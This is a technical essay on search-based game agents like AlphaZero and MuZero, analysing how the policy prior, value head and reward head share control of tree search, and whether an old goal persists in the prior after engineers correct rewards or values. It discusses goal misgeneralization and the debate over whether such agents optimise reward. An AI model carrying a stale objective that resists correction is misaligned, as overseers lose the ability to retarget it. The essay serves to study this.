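# Policy priors as carriers of goals in search-based agents

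## What are the policy prior, the value head and the reward head, and where could a goal sit among them?

AlphaZero, introduced by the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2017, is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it began by playing at random. Within a day of training, it could beat a champion program in each game. Its successor, MuZero, introduced in 2019, is not given the rules. It learns its own model of how a game responds to actions, so DeepMind could also train it on 57 Atari video games. Both programs use broadly the same method to choose actions. A neural network makes quick guesses about the current situation, and a tree search uses those guesses to explore possible futures before the program acts.

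AlphaZero and MuZero also behave as if they had goals. AlphaZero plays to win, and MuZero plays Ms. Pac-Man for points. It is less obvious where such a goal sits, because several learned outputs contribute to each decision. A policy proposes actions, a value estimate scores situations, and in MuZero a further output predicts reward. If an engineer worried about an agent's goal inspected its reward and value predictions and fixed whatever looked wrong, the policy would still contain whatever it had learned in earlier training. How much of the old goal the agent would still pursue depends on how these parts fit together, which is easiest to see by following a single move.

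### From board to move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as one function:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the board position and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output **p**, called the policy prior, is a list of probabilities, one per move. In chess the list has 4,672 entries, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. "Prior" means that these are the probabilities before the search begins. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) and *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) both note that the word has no Bayesian meaning here. The output *v* is a single number, the expected result of the game,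 where a loss counts −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. The part of the network that produces *v* is called the value head.

AlphaZero could play the most probable move and be done. Instead it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, with 800 simulations per move during training. The current position is the root of the tree and each branch is a move. A simulation starts at the root and walks down, and at every position *s* it takes the move *a* with the highest score under a rule named PUCT:

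$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives this form for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. *Q(s,a)* is the average of the evaluations the search has collected so far below move *a*. *P(s,a)* is the policy prior for that move. *N(s,a)* counts the simulations that have taken move *a* from *s*, and the sum under the square root counts the simulations that have taken any move *b* from *s*. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets the weight of exploration.

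The score is an estimate of how good the move is, plus a bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move gets more visits. In a position that 100 simulations have passed through, with the constant at 1.25, a move with a prior of 0.40 and 60 visits has a bonus of about 0.08, while a move with a prior of 0.04 and 4 visits has a bonus of 0.10. The bonuses are similar despite the tenfold gap in the priors, but only because the move with the higher prior has already had fifteen times as many visits.

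When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network runs once on that position. Its **p** supplies the priors for the new branches. The search then passes *v* back up the path, adding one to each branch's visit count and updating its *Q* with the new evaluation. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero scores the position by the rules instead of using the network's evaluation.

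After the last simulation, the program computes the visit distribution, written **π**, which is the share of simulations that went to each move at the root. In training, AlphaZero mixes some noise into the root's priors so that unlikely moves get a chance, and it picks its move at random in proportion to **π**. In matches it plays the most-visited move. *Q* and the prior affect the choice indirectly, by steering which moves get visits. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero work, traces one search from a game against the chess program Stockfish, with snapshots from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search explores pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero ends up playing a pawn to d5.

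MuZero isn't given the rules of the game, so it needs more components than AlphaZero to predict what a move leads to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, split its network into three functions. A representation function turns recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions) into a hidden state, a block of numbers that need not resemble the real game. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. A prediction function computes **p** and *v* from any hidden state. The reward head, which AlphaZero lacks, outputs the predicted immediate reward.

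The search then runs as before, with one difference in what goes back up the tree. A position on the path that lies *m* steps above the leaf receives

$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_m + \gamma^{m}\, v_{\text{leaf}}$$

which is the predicted rewards *r* between that position and the leaf, plus the value head's estimate at the leaf, with everything discounted by a factor γ per step (0.997 in Atari). Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales *Q* to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree. One consequence is that doubling every reward and value would leave the search's choices unchanged. The exploration constant also grows with the visit count, though barely: from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

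### What each part learns from

Very little of this design is specific to one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same search and network architecture learned Go, chess and shogi, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Nearly everything that distinguishes one of these agents from another, including its aims, must come from training.

AlphaZero trains on its own games. For each position it stores the visit distribution **π** that the search produced and the result *z* of the game, and it then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

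$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls the value head towards the actual result. The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so it pulls the policy towards the visit distribution. Researchers use the word "distillation" for training the policy network to reproduce the output of the search. The last term keeps the weights small.

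No term in the loss contains both **p** and *v*, so the loss doesn't penalise the network for giving a high prior to a move that leads to a position it values very poorly. The policy's term also doesn't include the result *z*. If the policy gave a move probability 0.40 and the search then spent 70% of its simulations on it, this term pushes the move's probability up equally strongly whether the player went on to win or lose. The result affects the policy indirectly. Results train the value head, better values change *Q* in later searches, *Q* changes where the visits go, and the visits become the policy's next target. In practice this loop should tend to keep the two heads roughly consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree on any given position.

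MuZero's loss has the same shape with one more term, summed over the real position and *K* = 5 imagined steps beyond it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[ E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each *E* is the error of one output at step *k*, measured against that output's target. The reward head learns to match the observed reward, and the policy learns the visit distribution, as before. The value target *z* is the final result in board games and a bootstrapped return in Atari, which adds the next ten observed rewards, discounted, to the search's estimate of everything after them. Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term for board games, where there are no rewards before the end. The reward head of a MuZero that plays Go is therefore never trained, and the head has a function only in settings like Atari.

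| Output | What it gives | Training target | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prior | A probability for each action | The visit distribution from earlier searches | Scales the exploration bonus |
| Value head | Expected outcome or return from a state | Game results, or ten observed rewards plus a search estimate | Scores the leaf and so feeds *Q* |
| Reward head (MuZero only) | Reward for one imagined step | Observed rewards | Adds to *Q* along the path |

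The heads are less separate in the network than in the table. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the policy and value heads are a few layers each on one deep shared trunk, so the value loss also shapes the features that the policy head reads. When Silver and colleagues compared architectures on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, merging separate policy and value networks into one slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) They credit the gain partly to more efficient computation but more to the common representation. The shared trunk also means that information about winning can reach the policy head's inputs without passing through the visit distribution.

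### Where an engineer would look for the objective

The reward head predicts the reward for one step at a time, in the same units as the real reward. Anyone with access to the game can check a prediction by taking the action and comparing the predicted reward with the actual one. If the prediction is wrong, or if the designers have changed their minds about what to reward, they can retrain or replace that output. AlphaZero's counterpart is even easier to inspect, because it is ordinary code that scores a finished game.

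The reward head may supply only a small part of the search's evaluation. In a game that gives one point per step forever, with a discount of 0.997, the whole future is worth about 333 points. If a simulation stops five steps ahead, the reward head supplies about 5 of those points and the value head supplies the other 328. An engineer who corrected only the reward head would leave the search relying almost entirely on value estimates trained on the old reward.

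The value head also gives one number per state, so one can give it two states and see which it scores higher. But its number is harder to interpret than the reward head's, because it forecasts the reward this particular agent will go on to collect. A low value may mean that the state offers little reward, or equally that the agent plays such states badly.

The policy is the third place a goal could sit, and a goal is harder to check for there. The policy's output ranks actions without predicting outcomes, so it can't be compared directly with the intended reward. Its training target doesn't include reward either. But the policy holds a compressed record of what earlier searches settled on, and those searches depended on the rewards and values in use at the time. Replacing the reward head leaves that record in place until new searches overwrite it.

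### Goal content, skill and habit

Whether that record amounts to a goal depends on the definition of "goal". Here, goal content means whatever in a component makes the agent favour some outcomes over others, as distinct from its skill at reaching them. Research on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong thing in a new setting, already uses this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the standard definition, in which the policy keeps acting capably but earns low reward, as though it were optimising some other goal, its "behavioral objective". An agent that had only lost its skill would also earn low reward, but because it acted incompetently.

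The best-known case comes from a platform game in which the designers intended the agent to reach a coin, which lay at the far end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined the agent's policy and value estimate separately. The policy moved the agent as far right as it could go, even past a wall, while the value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall. Neither tracked the coin. The result shows that two parts of one agent can hold different goal content, but it does not transfer directly to AlphaZero, because this agent used no tree search and its policy learned directly from the value estimate.

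The distinction is harder to draw in a chess-playing prior. Suppose the policy puts 90% of its probability on a move that forces checkmate. It may contain knowledge of how to win, meaning that somewhere the network computes that this move leads to mate. It may contain a preference for winning, which would have led it to another winning move if this one had been unavailable. Or it may contain a habit, a link from positions that look like this one to moves like this one, with no representation of mate anywhere. All three produce the same 90% on ordinary chess positions, but their effects differ when the position or the rules change. If the usual mating move is blocked, a preference should lead the policy to another way to win, whereas a habit gives no particular reason to expect that. If the rules change so that checkmate loses, knowledge of mating moves becomes knowledge of what to avoid.

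PUCT always adds the prior as a bonus and cannot treat a high prior as a warning. A prior that holds only knowledge of how to win therefore still pushes the search towards winning, even after winning is no longer rewarded. Grill and colleagues make this push precise by showing that the visit distribution approximates a compromise between high value and closeness to the prior. An agent can thus lean towards its old outcomes without any part of the policy representing them as desirable, which makes it hard to settle by inspection alone whether the prior holds a goal.

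### Four tests

Experiments can still narrow down where a goal could sit. Most existing ones measure playing strength and were not designed to locate goals, so it helps to specify what each kind could establish.

Removing the search tests whether the policy alone can reach the outcomes the agent reached with search. Without search, an agent can choose moves from the policy head or by comparing values one move ahead, but only the first method tests the prior. In some of the MuZero variants that Hamrick and colleagues built, the agent used search during training, to compute learning targets or to choose actions, but chose its actions at evaluation directly from the policy prior. Full MuZero also searched at evaluation. If the policy alone still reaches the same outcomes, correcting the reward and value heads of an agent that acts this way will not change its next move, because neither head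 helps choose it. Success would not show whether the policy holds a preference or a very large stock of habits. Failure would also be ambiguous, because a player can be trying to win but play badly.

The reverse experiment tests whether the prior is needed by removing it, for instance by giving every legal move the same probability, while keeping the search, the value head and the reward head. If the agent still pursues the same outcomes, the remaining parts are enough to sustain the pursuit. If its play collapses, the cause is probably that the search has too few simulations for each move. An empty Go board has 362 possible moves, counting the pass, so 800 simulations spread evenly over them come to about two each. With so few, the agent would play badly whatever its goal, so weaker play is little evidence that it has lost the goal.

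In a conflict test, the prior favours one action and the value estimate favours another, either because the experimenters arranged the conflict or because they searched for positions where it occurs. The agent's action shows which component had control at that number of simulations and that setting of the exploration constant, and changing either may change the result. The result bears on goals only when the two components favour different outcomes. If both favour winning but differ on whether a sacrifice works, they differ about chess and not about goals. Conflicts over outcomes are hard to construct in a game whose only reward is for winning.

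Changing the reward and watching whether the old behaviour persists comes closest to the engineer's problem. Persistence is direct evidence that something in the agent still carries the earlier objective, but that something may not be the prior. If the experimenters replaced the reward head and left the value head alone, the old values could explain all of the persistence, as the arithmetic with the 333 points suggests. If they let the whole network retrain, slow learning would look the same as a persistent goal for a while, and the shared trunk makes it hard to retrain one head without disturbing the other. The cleanest design would give the search correct rewards and values for the new objective, freeze the old prior, and measure which outcomes the agent reaches as the number of simulations grows.

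## How far does the prior decide what search chooses, and does more search remove its influence?

If someone froze an agent's old prior and gave its search correct rewards and values, part of the result would be predictable from the PUCT rule alone. The rule determines how strongly the prior influences visit counts at any given number of simulations. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al.) quantifies this influence by showing that PUCT, which DeepMind's engineers designed by hand, comes close to solving a well-defined optimisation problem in which the prior has an explicit weight. That weight shrinks slowly as the search gets longer, and a move that the prior rates as very unlikely can receive no simulations even in searches far longer than these agents usually run.

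### A compromise between value and prior

Take one position with |*A*| legal moves. Let *N* be the number of simulations that have passed through it and *n<sub>a</sub>* the number that took move *a*. Grill and colleagues define the visit distribution with one extra visit per move, to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1+n_a}{|A|+N}$$

With this definition, PUCT's exploration bonus becomes

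$$c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a} = \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

so each simulation goes to the move with the highest *Q(a)* + λ*P(a)*/π(*a*). Since the search always visits the move with the highest score, and visiting brings that score down, the scores draw level over time. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the end point in just this way, as the distribution at which every move has the same score. If α is that common score, then *Q(a)* + λ*P(a)*/π(*a*) = α for every move, and rearranging gives the share of visits that each move should end up with:

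$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

The number α is whatever makes the shares add up to 1, and it always lies above the highest *Q*.

These shares are also the answer to an optimisation problem. Among all ways *y* of spreading probability over the moves, they maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P,y) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

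The first term is the value the agent would expect if it picked moves with probabilities *y*. The second term, the KL divergence, penalizes departing from the prior. Differentiating the objective with respect to *y(a)* gives *Q(a)* + λ*P(a)*/*y(a)*, which is the PUCT score again. So PUCT gives each visit to the move that raises the objective fastest.

The factor λ sets how much weight closeness to the prior gets relative to value. Once the simulations well outnumber the legal moves, λ is close to *c*/√*N*, so halving the prior's weight takes four times as many simulations. λ rises until there are as many simulations as moves (362 on an empty Go board) and then falls, although Grill and colleagues describe it as decreasing in *N*. When there are fewer simulations than moves, the extra visit added to each move makes up most of the visit distribution, so the formula is a poor guide to where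 the real visits go.

If π* stayed fixed during the search, no move's share of the visits could differ from it by more than (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*). That limit is about 2 percentage points for two moves and 50 simulations, but 31 points for 362 moves and 800 simulations, which is a weak guarantee. In a real search, π* also changes as the *Q* values change. Grill and colleagues compared MuZero with a version that used the exact solution in place of the visit distribution on Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, the exact version scored far higher. From about 24 simulations on, the scores were comparable. This fits the theory, although game scores are only indirect evidence that the two distributions agree.

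### Two moves, more and more simulations

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the prior gives the first 0.95 and the second 0.05. The search values them at 0.0 and 0.2, so the second is better by a tenth of the range from a certain loss to a certain win. Suppose also that these values stay fixed and *c* is 1.25.

At 50 simulations, λ is 1.25 × √50 / 52, or about 0.170, and the shares add up to 1 when α is about 0.229. The first move then gets 0.170 × 0.95 / 0.229, or 71% of the visits. An agent that plays its most-visited move would therefore play the first move, even though its search rates that move as worse. At 800 simulations, λ falls to 0.044 and the first move's share falls to 21%.

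With two moves, the preference flips when each has half the visits, which happens when the gap in value equals 2λ times the gap in priors. Here that means λ = 0.2/1.8, or 0.111, which the search reaches after about 122 simulations. If the second move were better by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the flip would take about 500 simulations, and if it were better by 0.02, about 12,700. Search therefore overrides the prior quickly when the gap in value is large, but the prior decides most choices between moves of similar value.

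If an engineer installs a new objective but leaves the old prior in place, then at a fixed number of simulations, the new values override the prior only where they differ enough between moves. Making the new rewards larger wouldn't help in MuZero, because it rescales its values, so the size of a gap matters only relative to the other gaps in the tree.

The search also never completely stops visiting the first move. The move's share of visits falls roughly as 5.9/√*N*, so it is still about 6% at 10,000 simulations. Frankston and Howard show the same thing with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. Starting from equal priors, PUCT keeps giving the worse machine a share of order 1/√*N*. These remaining visits have no effect in match play, but in training they affect both the moves AlphaZero samples and the target for its next prior.

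### The other order of the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and many other reinforcement learning algorithms use the opposite order, KL(*y*, *P*). The solution then changes to

$$y(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Expanding the penalty shows what this does. The objective becomes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,\big[\,Q(a) + \lambda \log P(a)\,\big] \;+\; \lambda\,H(y)$$

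where *H(y)* is the entropy of *y*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The log of the prior now sits in the same bracket as the value and adds to it like a reward. In the two-move example, the difference in log prior is log 0.95 − log 0.05, or 2.94. Multiplied by λ, that is a bonus of 0.50 for the first move at 50 simulations and 0.13 at 800, against its deficit in value of 0.2.

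So an agent of this kind maximises value plus a bonus for doing what its policy already tends to do. Mathematically, this bonus is the closest the prior comes to being a goal, but it depends on the moves themselves rather than the outcomes they lead to.

The two orders give quite different shares to the first move, even with the same λ:

| Simulations | λ | Share of first move, KL(*P*, *y*), as in PUCT | Share of first move, KL(*y*, *P*) |
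|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 71% | 85% |
| 122 | 0.111 | 50% | 76% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 21% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 6% | 0.0002% |

With the second order, the move with the highest prior probability stays ahead for longer, until about 335 simulations, and then its probability drops almost to zero. PUCT's order prevents such a drop, because KL(*P*, *y*) becomes infinite if *y* gives zero probability to any move that has a nonzero probability under the prior. Frankston and Howard find the exponential formula appealing and easy to compute, but they suspect that it penalises the least-favoured moves too much.

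Some working systems do use the exponential form, including Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, variants from 2022 designed to learn from few simulations. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero-style and MuZero-style training on Go, Othello and Atari, describes how they choose a move. The program adds random noise to the policy network's logits (log probabilities, up to a constant) and keeps the *k* moves with the highest totals. It divides the simulations among those moves, giving more to the better ones as it goes, and then plays the move with the highest sum of noise, logit and a rescaled *Q*. The prior therefore affects the choice twice, first by determining, together with the noise, which moves the program searches, and then by adding to their values in the final sum. The agent can't simulate or play a move outside the *k*, however high its value.

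Among the moves that the search does consider, the prior loses influence faster than it does under PUCT. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the multiplier on *Q* grows linearly with the visit count of the most-visited move, so the prior's relative weight falls roughly as 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*.

### Moves that the search never tries

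The two-move example assumed that the search had a value for both moves. A move with no visits has no value yet, so the program needs a default. The default is zero in Frankston and Howard's description of AlphaZero. Grill and colleagues' MuZero uses the lowest value in the current tree.

Consider a move with a prior of 0.001 whose default value is 0.3 below the favourite's current value. Say that there is only one other move, the favourite, with a prior of 0.999, and that it has had all the visits so far. The search will try the unlikely move once

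$$c \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{N} \;>\; 0.3 + c \times 0.999 \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

The last term is the favourite's own bonus, which is tiny by then. With *c* at 1.25, the condition holds once √*N* passes 244, so the first visit comes after roughly 60,000 simulations, about 75 times AlphaZero's training budget of 800. Even if the default were no lower than the favourite's value, the first visit would come only after about 1,000 simulations.

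Some features of the real programs make the search try the move sooner. MuZero's growing exploration constant would bring the first visit forward to about 24,000 simulations. AlphaZero's exploration noise can have a much larger effect, because the number of simulations before the first visit varies roughly with the inverse square of the prior. If the noise raised this move's prior from 0.001 to 0.01, the search would try it after about 760 simulations, just within the budget. But AlphaZero adds this noise only at the root and only during training.

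Other rules can delay the unlikely move's first visit much longer. UCT, the classical tree-search rule from before AlphaZero, provably finds the best move in the limit. Grill and colleagues give a version of UCT with a prior, in which the bonus for an untried move grows with the square root of log *N* instead of the square root of *N*. With the same *c*, the unlikely move would get its first visit after about 10<sup>25</sup> simulations.

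Moves with almost no prior probability are a harder problem for the engineer than the close calls. Before its first visit, such a move has a default deficit of 0.3, because the value head has not yet evaluated the position it leads to. Even perfect reward and value heads would not change that until search visited the move. If a move was pointless under the old objective, earlier searches would have ignored it and the policy would have learned to give it almost no probability. If a new objective then makes that move the best one, an 800-simulation search is likely to miss it. The agent would keep behaving as though it had its old objective, even though the prior has only kept search from trying the move.

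### Priors deeper in the tree

So far the values have been fixed. In a real search, *Q* is an average over simulations, and the priors at deeper positions help decide where those simulations go. Suppose a root move leads to a position where the agent moves again, as in Atari, with the same two options as before (priors of 0.95 and 0.05, values of 0.0 and 0.2). An agent that played well from there would get 0.2, but the position's value in the tree is the average over its visits. Because the prior at that position favors the worse option, only 29% of the first 50 visits go to the better one, and the average is about 0.06. After 800 visits it is about 0.16, so the search still undervalues the root move.

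Deeper positions also receive fewer simulations than the root, so the prior keeps more of its weight there. Grill and colleagues note that this makes the root's values slightly low. It may also explain one of their ablations. At 5 simulations on Ms. Pac-Man, most of the improvement came from using the exact solution as the training target. At 50 simulations, neither training on the exact solution nor acting on it helped noticeably, but using it to choose branches inside the tree still did. They suggest that this benefit comes from the deeper positions, where visit counts are small.

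A toy game from Frankston and Howard shows that the prior at a later choice can reverse the decision at the root. The player can go left and receive 1, or go right and face a second choice between −3 and 2. The best plan is to go right twice and receive 2. If the search averaged the second choice using a prior that rates both options equally, it would value going right at −0.5 and the player would go left. When the search also improves the policy at the second choice, it values going right at about 1.98, and after about 1,000 simulations going right gets 98.4% of the probability.

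In chess or Go, every other level of the search tree consists of the opponent's moves, and the same network supplies their priors. A bad root move can look sound for a long time if the only reply that refutes it has a prior of 0.001. How long the search takes to reach that reply also depends on the number of visits to the position after the root move, which is only part of the total.

The search therefore starts by modelling an opponent who plays the moves the agent itself would favour. Suppose again that checkmate now loses, and that an engineer has corrected the scoring and the value head but kept the old prior. At first, the search would model an opponent who still tries to give checkmate, so the agent would overrate any position in which the opponent could do so. More simulations would correct this error, at a rate set by λ.

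### Branwen and Turner on what AlphaZero optimises

The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner have argued over whether AlphaZero maximises reward. Turner is known for claiming that trained agents don't optimise reward, and holds that this is true of AlphaZero too. Turner argues that training a network to evaluate positions from a reward signal, then searching over those evaluations, does not produce a system that directly optimises the signal or cares about it. The system may instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner grants that reward would be the main target if most of the optimisation came from tree search on the reward itself.

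Branwen replies that tree search is optimal in the limit. If the tree grows for long enough, it becomes the complete game tree, with the true reward at every leaf, and errors in the network's evaluations no longer matter. On this view the network is a cache of results that the search could have worked out without it, and adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes. Branwen also points out that when such programs are ahead in Go or chess, they give up territory or pieces to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take big risks. They maximize the probability of winning and ignore the margin, because only wins earned reward.

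For AlphaZero, which has exact rules, the formula supports Branwen's claim about the limit. An untried move's bonus grows with √*N* without bound, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero, at every position in the tree. Real games end, and the rules determine the final score. Each position adds only one network evaluation to its own average, and that evaluation counts for less and less as the search continues, while λ goes to zero. The network therefore affects only how long the search takes to reach perfect play.

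The delay can be enormous. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that UCT visits every part of the tree infinitely often, and so is sound in the limit, yet can take a number of simulations that grows doubly exponentially with depth, or faster, before it settles down. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired a gap in the proofs and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. Their example is a chain of *D* choices between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first choice pays almost 1, and stopping later pays steadily less, down to nothing, but going on to the very end pays 1. A search that judges by averages keeps finding that stopping early pays better. Before it first reaches the end, AlphaZero's rule needs at least

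$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(c'D)\rfloor}}$$

simulations, where *c′* is the exploration constant times the prior of one half that each option has. With 20 choices and an exploration constant of 4, that comes to 2<sup>256</sup>. Checking every line of a full binary tree of the same depth would take about a million steps.

Orseau and Munos set both priors equal, so the delay doesn't require a misleading prior. They also chose a worst case, and their bound assumes a search that averages the payoffs it has seen, has no value network, and revisits finished games as if they were new. A good value network might recognise early in the chain that the end is worth reaching. But an agent that needs its value network to reach the end is relying on a learned evaluation, which is the situation Turner describes.

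The same is true at the search lengths AlphaZero used in training. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, λ is about 0.04 after 800 simulations, and in the opening or middlegame very few of those simulations reach the end of a game. Nearly everything in *Q* then comes from the value head, so the agent maximises its learned evaluation, tilted towards the prior. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* makes the general point in its definitions that improving a policy according to approximate values does not by itself guarantee an improvement in true value.

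Turner's argument also has a gap, because the formula gives the size of the prior's influence without showing that it favours anything other than reward. If training has made the prior and the value head accurate, a finite search that uses them will also approximately maximise reward. Branwen's examples are good evidence against some alternative goals, such as capturing pieces or winning by a large margin. But they can't distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues winning, which Turner also lists as a mere correlate of reward. In ordinary chess the two always coincide, so the disagreement doesn't affect play until somebody changes what the agent should do.

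MuZero fits the cache comparison less well. A program can discard a cache because it can compute the stored results again. AlphaZero has the rules, so it could recompute everything given enough time. MuZero has only its learned model, and a longer search converges on the best plan according to that model, errors included. In board games, MuZero doesn't score finished games inside its search tree, so it relies on learned values however long it searches. Branwen's second argument, that the value estimates come from reward and training keeps correcting them, does apply to MuZero. The argument holds while the agent is still training on the right rewards, but it gives no assurance about an agent whose weights are frozen.

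The effect of a longer search also depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a MuZero network trained on Go with 800 simulations per search and another trained on Ms. Pac-Man with 50, varying the number of simulations at test time. Longer searches helped far more in Go. They take this as a sign that planning with a model matters most where precise calculation is important. The result also suggests that in a game like Ms. Pac-Man the network settles more of the agent's behaviour before the search begins, although similar scores from shorter and longer searches do not prove that the agent made similar choices.

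### How newer search rules weigh the prior

PUCT is no longer the only way to combine the prior with value. Several search rules published since late 2025 change the balance between the two. Most were designed to win more games or score more points, so their effect on where a goal could persist is incidental.

*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) reverses Grill and colleagues' derivation. It starts from a search rule that has no prior, finds the underlying optimisation problem, and adds a prior to it. One of the resulting rules multiplies the main part of the prior's bonus by the spread of the values found below each move, so the prior counts for more when simulations return widely different values than when they return similar ones. The new rules matched or beat their standard counterparts across the benchmarks.

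Frankston and Howard give the prior more control over where the search looks. Their algorithm, RMCTS, uses one simulation on each position and divides the rest among its moves in proportion to the prior, instead of choosing branches by PUCT. It applies Grill and colleagues' formula only afterwards, at every position, working back up from the leaves. Because the whole tree is known in advance, the network can evaluate it in large batches. In Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, RMCTS was often more than 40 times as fast as the standard search for a single position. With 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost to the standard search at Othello by an average of 4 discs over 64 games. With 512 simulations against the standard search's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time.

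Some unlikely moves do better in a tree laid out entirely by the prior than under PUCT. With 800 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.001 has about an 80% chance of receiving one in such a tree, whereas under PUCT it might not receive one until 60,000 had been run. If that one evaluation put the move 0.2 above a favourite with a prior of 0.999, and *c* were 1.25, the formula would give the move about 78% of the probability. A single value-head estimate, which might well be wrong, would then outweigh the prior.

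Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, address this weakness directly. Their rule keeps the exponential form but gives every move its own temperature:

$$y(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(a)}{\eta(a)}\right), \qquad \eta(a) = \beta\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2(a)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

*A(a)* is the move's advantage, meaning its value minus the prior-weighted average value of all the moves. σ²(*a*) is the uncertainty in that advantage, τ² is the size of advantage expected beforehand, and β is a constant. In tree search, the uncertainty in a move's value is assumed to be inversely proportional to its visit count. A move with few visits therefore has a high temperature, so its value hardly counts and its share stays close to the prior. For a move with many visits, the value counts almost in full. Gumbel AlphaZero had used a single temperature for the whole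 position, set by its most-visited move, so it gave as much weight to a value based on one visit as to a value based on hundreds.

After training on 9×9 Go, agents using the new rule were 107.8 Elo stronger on average than Gumbel AlphaZero. The lead grew to 277 Elo when the researchers added a network head that predicts a separate value for every move. The same head made the original Gumbel AlphaZero weaker, probably because it had no way to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. These results measure playing strength, but the head also matters for moves the search never tries, because it replaces their default value with an estimate specific to each move. An engineer would also have to inspect this learned output after a change of objective.

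*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also changes which moves the search considers. It runs many simulations in parallel and draws their moves from a flattened version of the usual mixture of prior and value, so that the simulations don't all follow the same path. It then reweights the results to undo the flattening, so the search examines unlikely moves more often without giving them more weight in the averages.

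*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) deals with simulated robots, whose continuous actions are too numerous to try one by one. Before the robot moves, the program draws a handful of candidates from the prior and the search picks the best. The program then raises the prior around it and draws new candidates for another round. In the paper's configuration, one round multiplies the odds of each joint's winning setting by about 1.65 relative to settings far from it. The best candidate so far always stays in the pool. Later rounds therefore partly follow a prior that the search itself has changed.

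None of these rules simply switches the prior off as the search gets longer. Under the rule in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, taken as written, unlimited visits bring the uncertainty to zero but the temperature only down to β, so the prior keeps some influence. In the two-move example, with β at 0.05, the move with the higher prior probability would keep about 26% of the probability however long the search ran. Removing the old prior's influence under this rule takes new rounds of learning, not just a longer search. Oren and colleagues prove that if the rule is applied repeatedly, each time to the policy from the previous round, and the errors in the values shrink to zero, then all the probability ends up on the best moves.

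## How well does the policy act when search is removed?

Every search rule described so far uses both the prior and the value estimates. An agent that skips the search and plays straight from its policy head uses only the prior, so its results show what the policy can achieve alone. In Go and chess, such policies can match strong human players, but they are far weaker than the same networks with search. In many video games and simulated-robot tasks, policies without search score almost as well as the full agent.

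### Go

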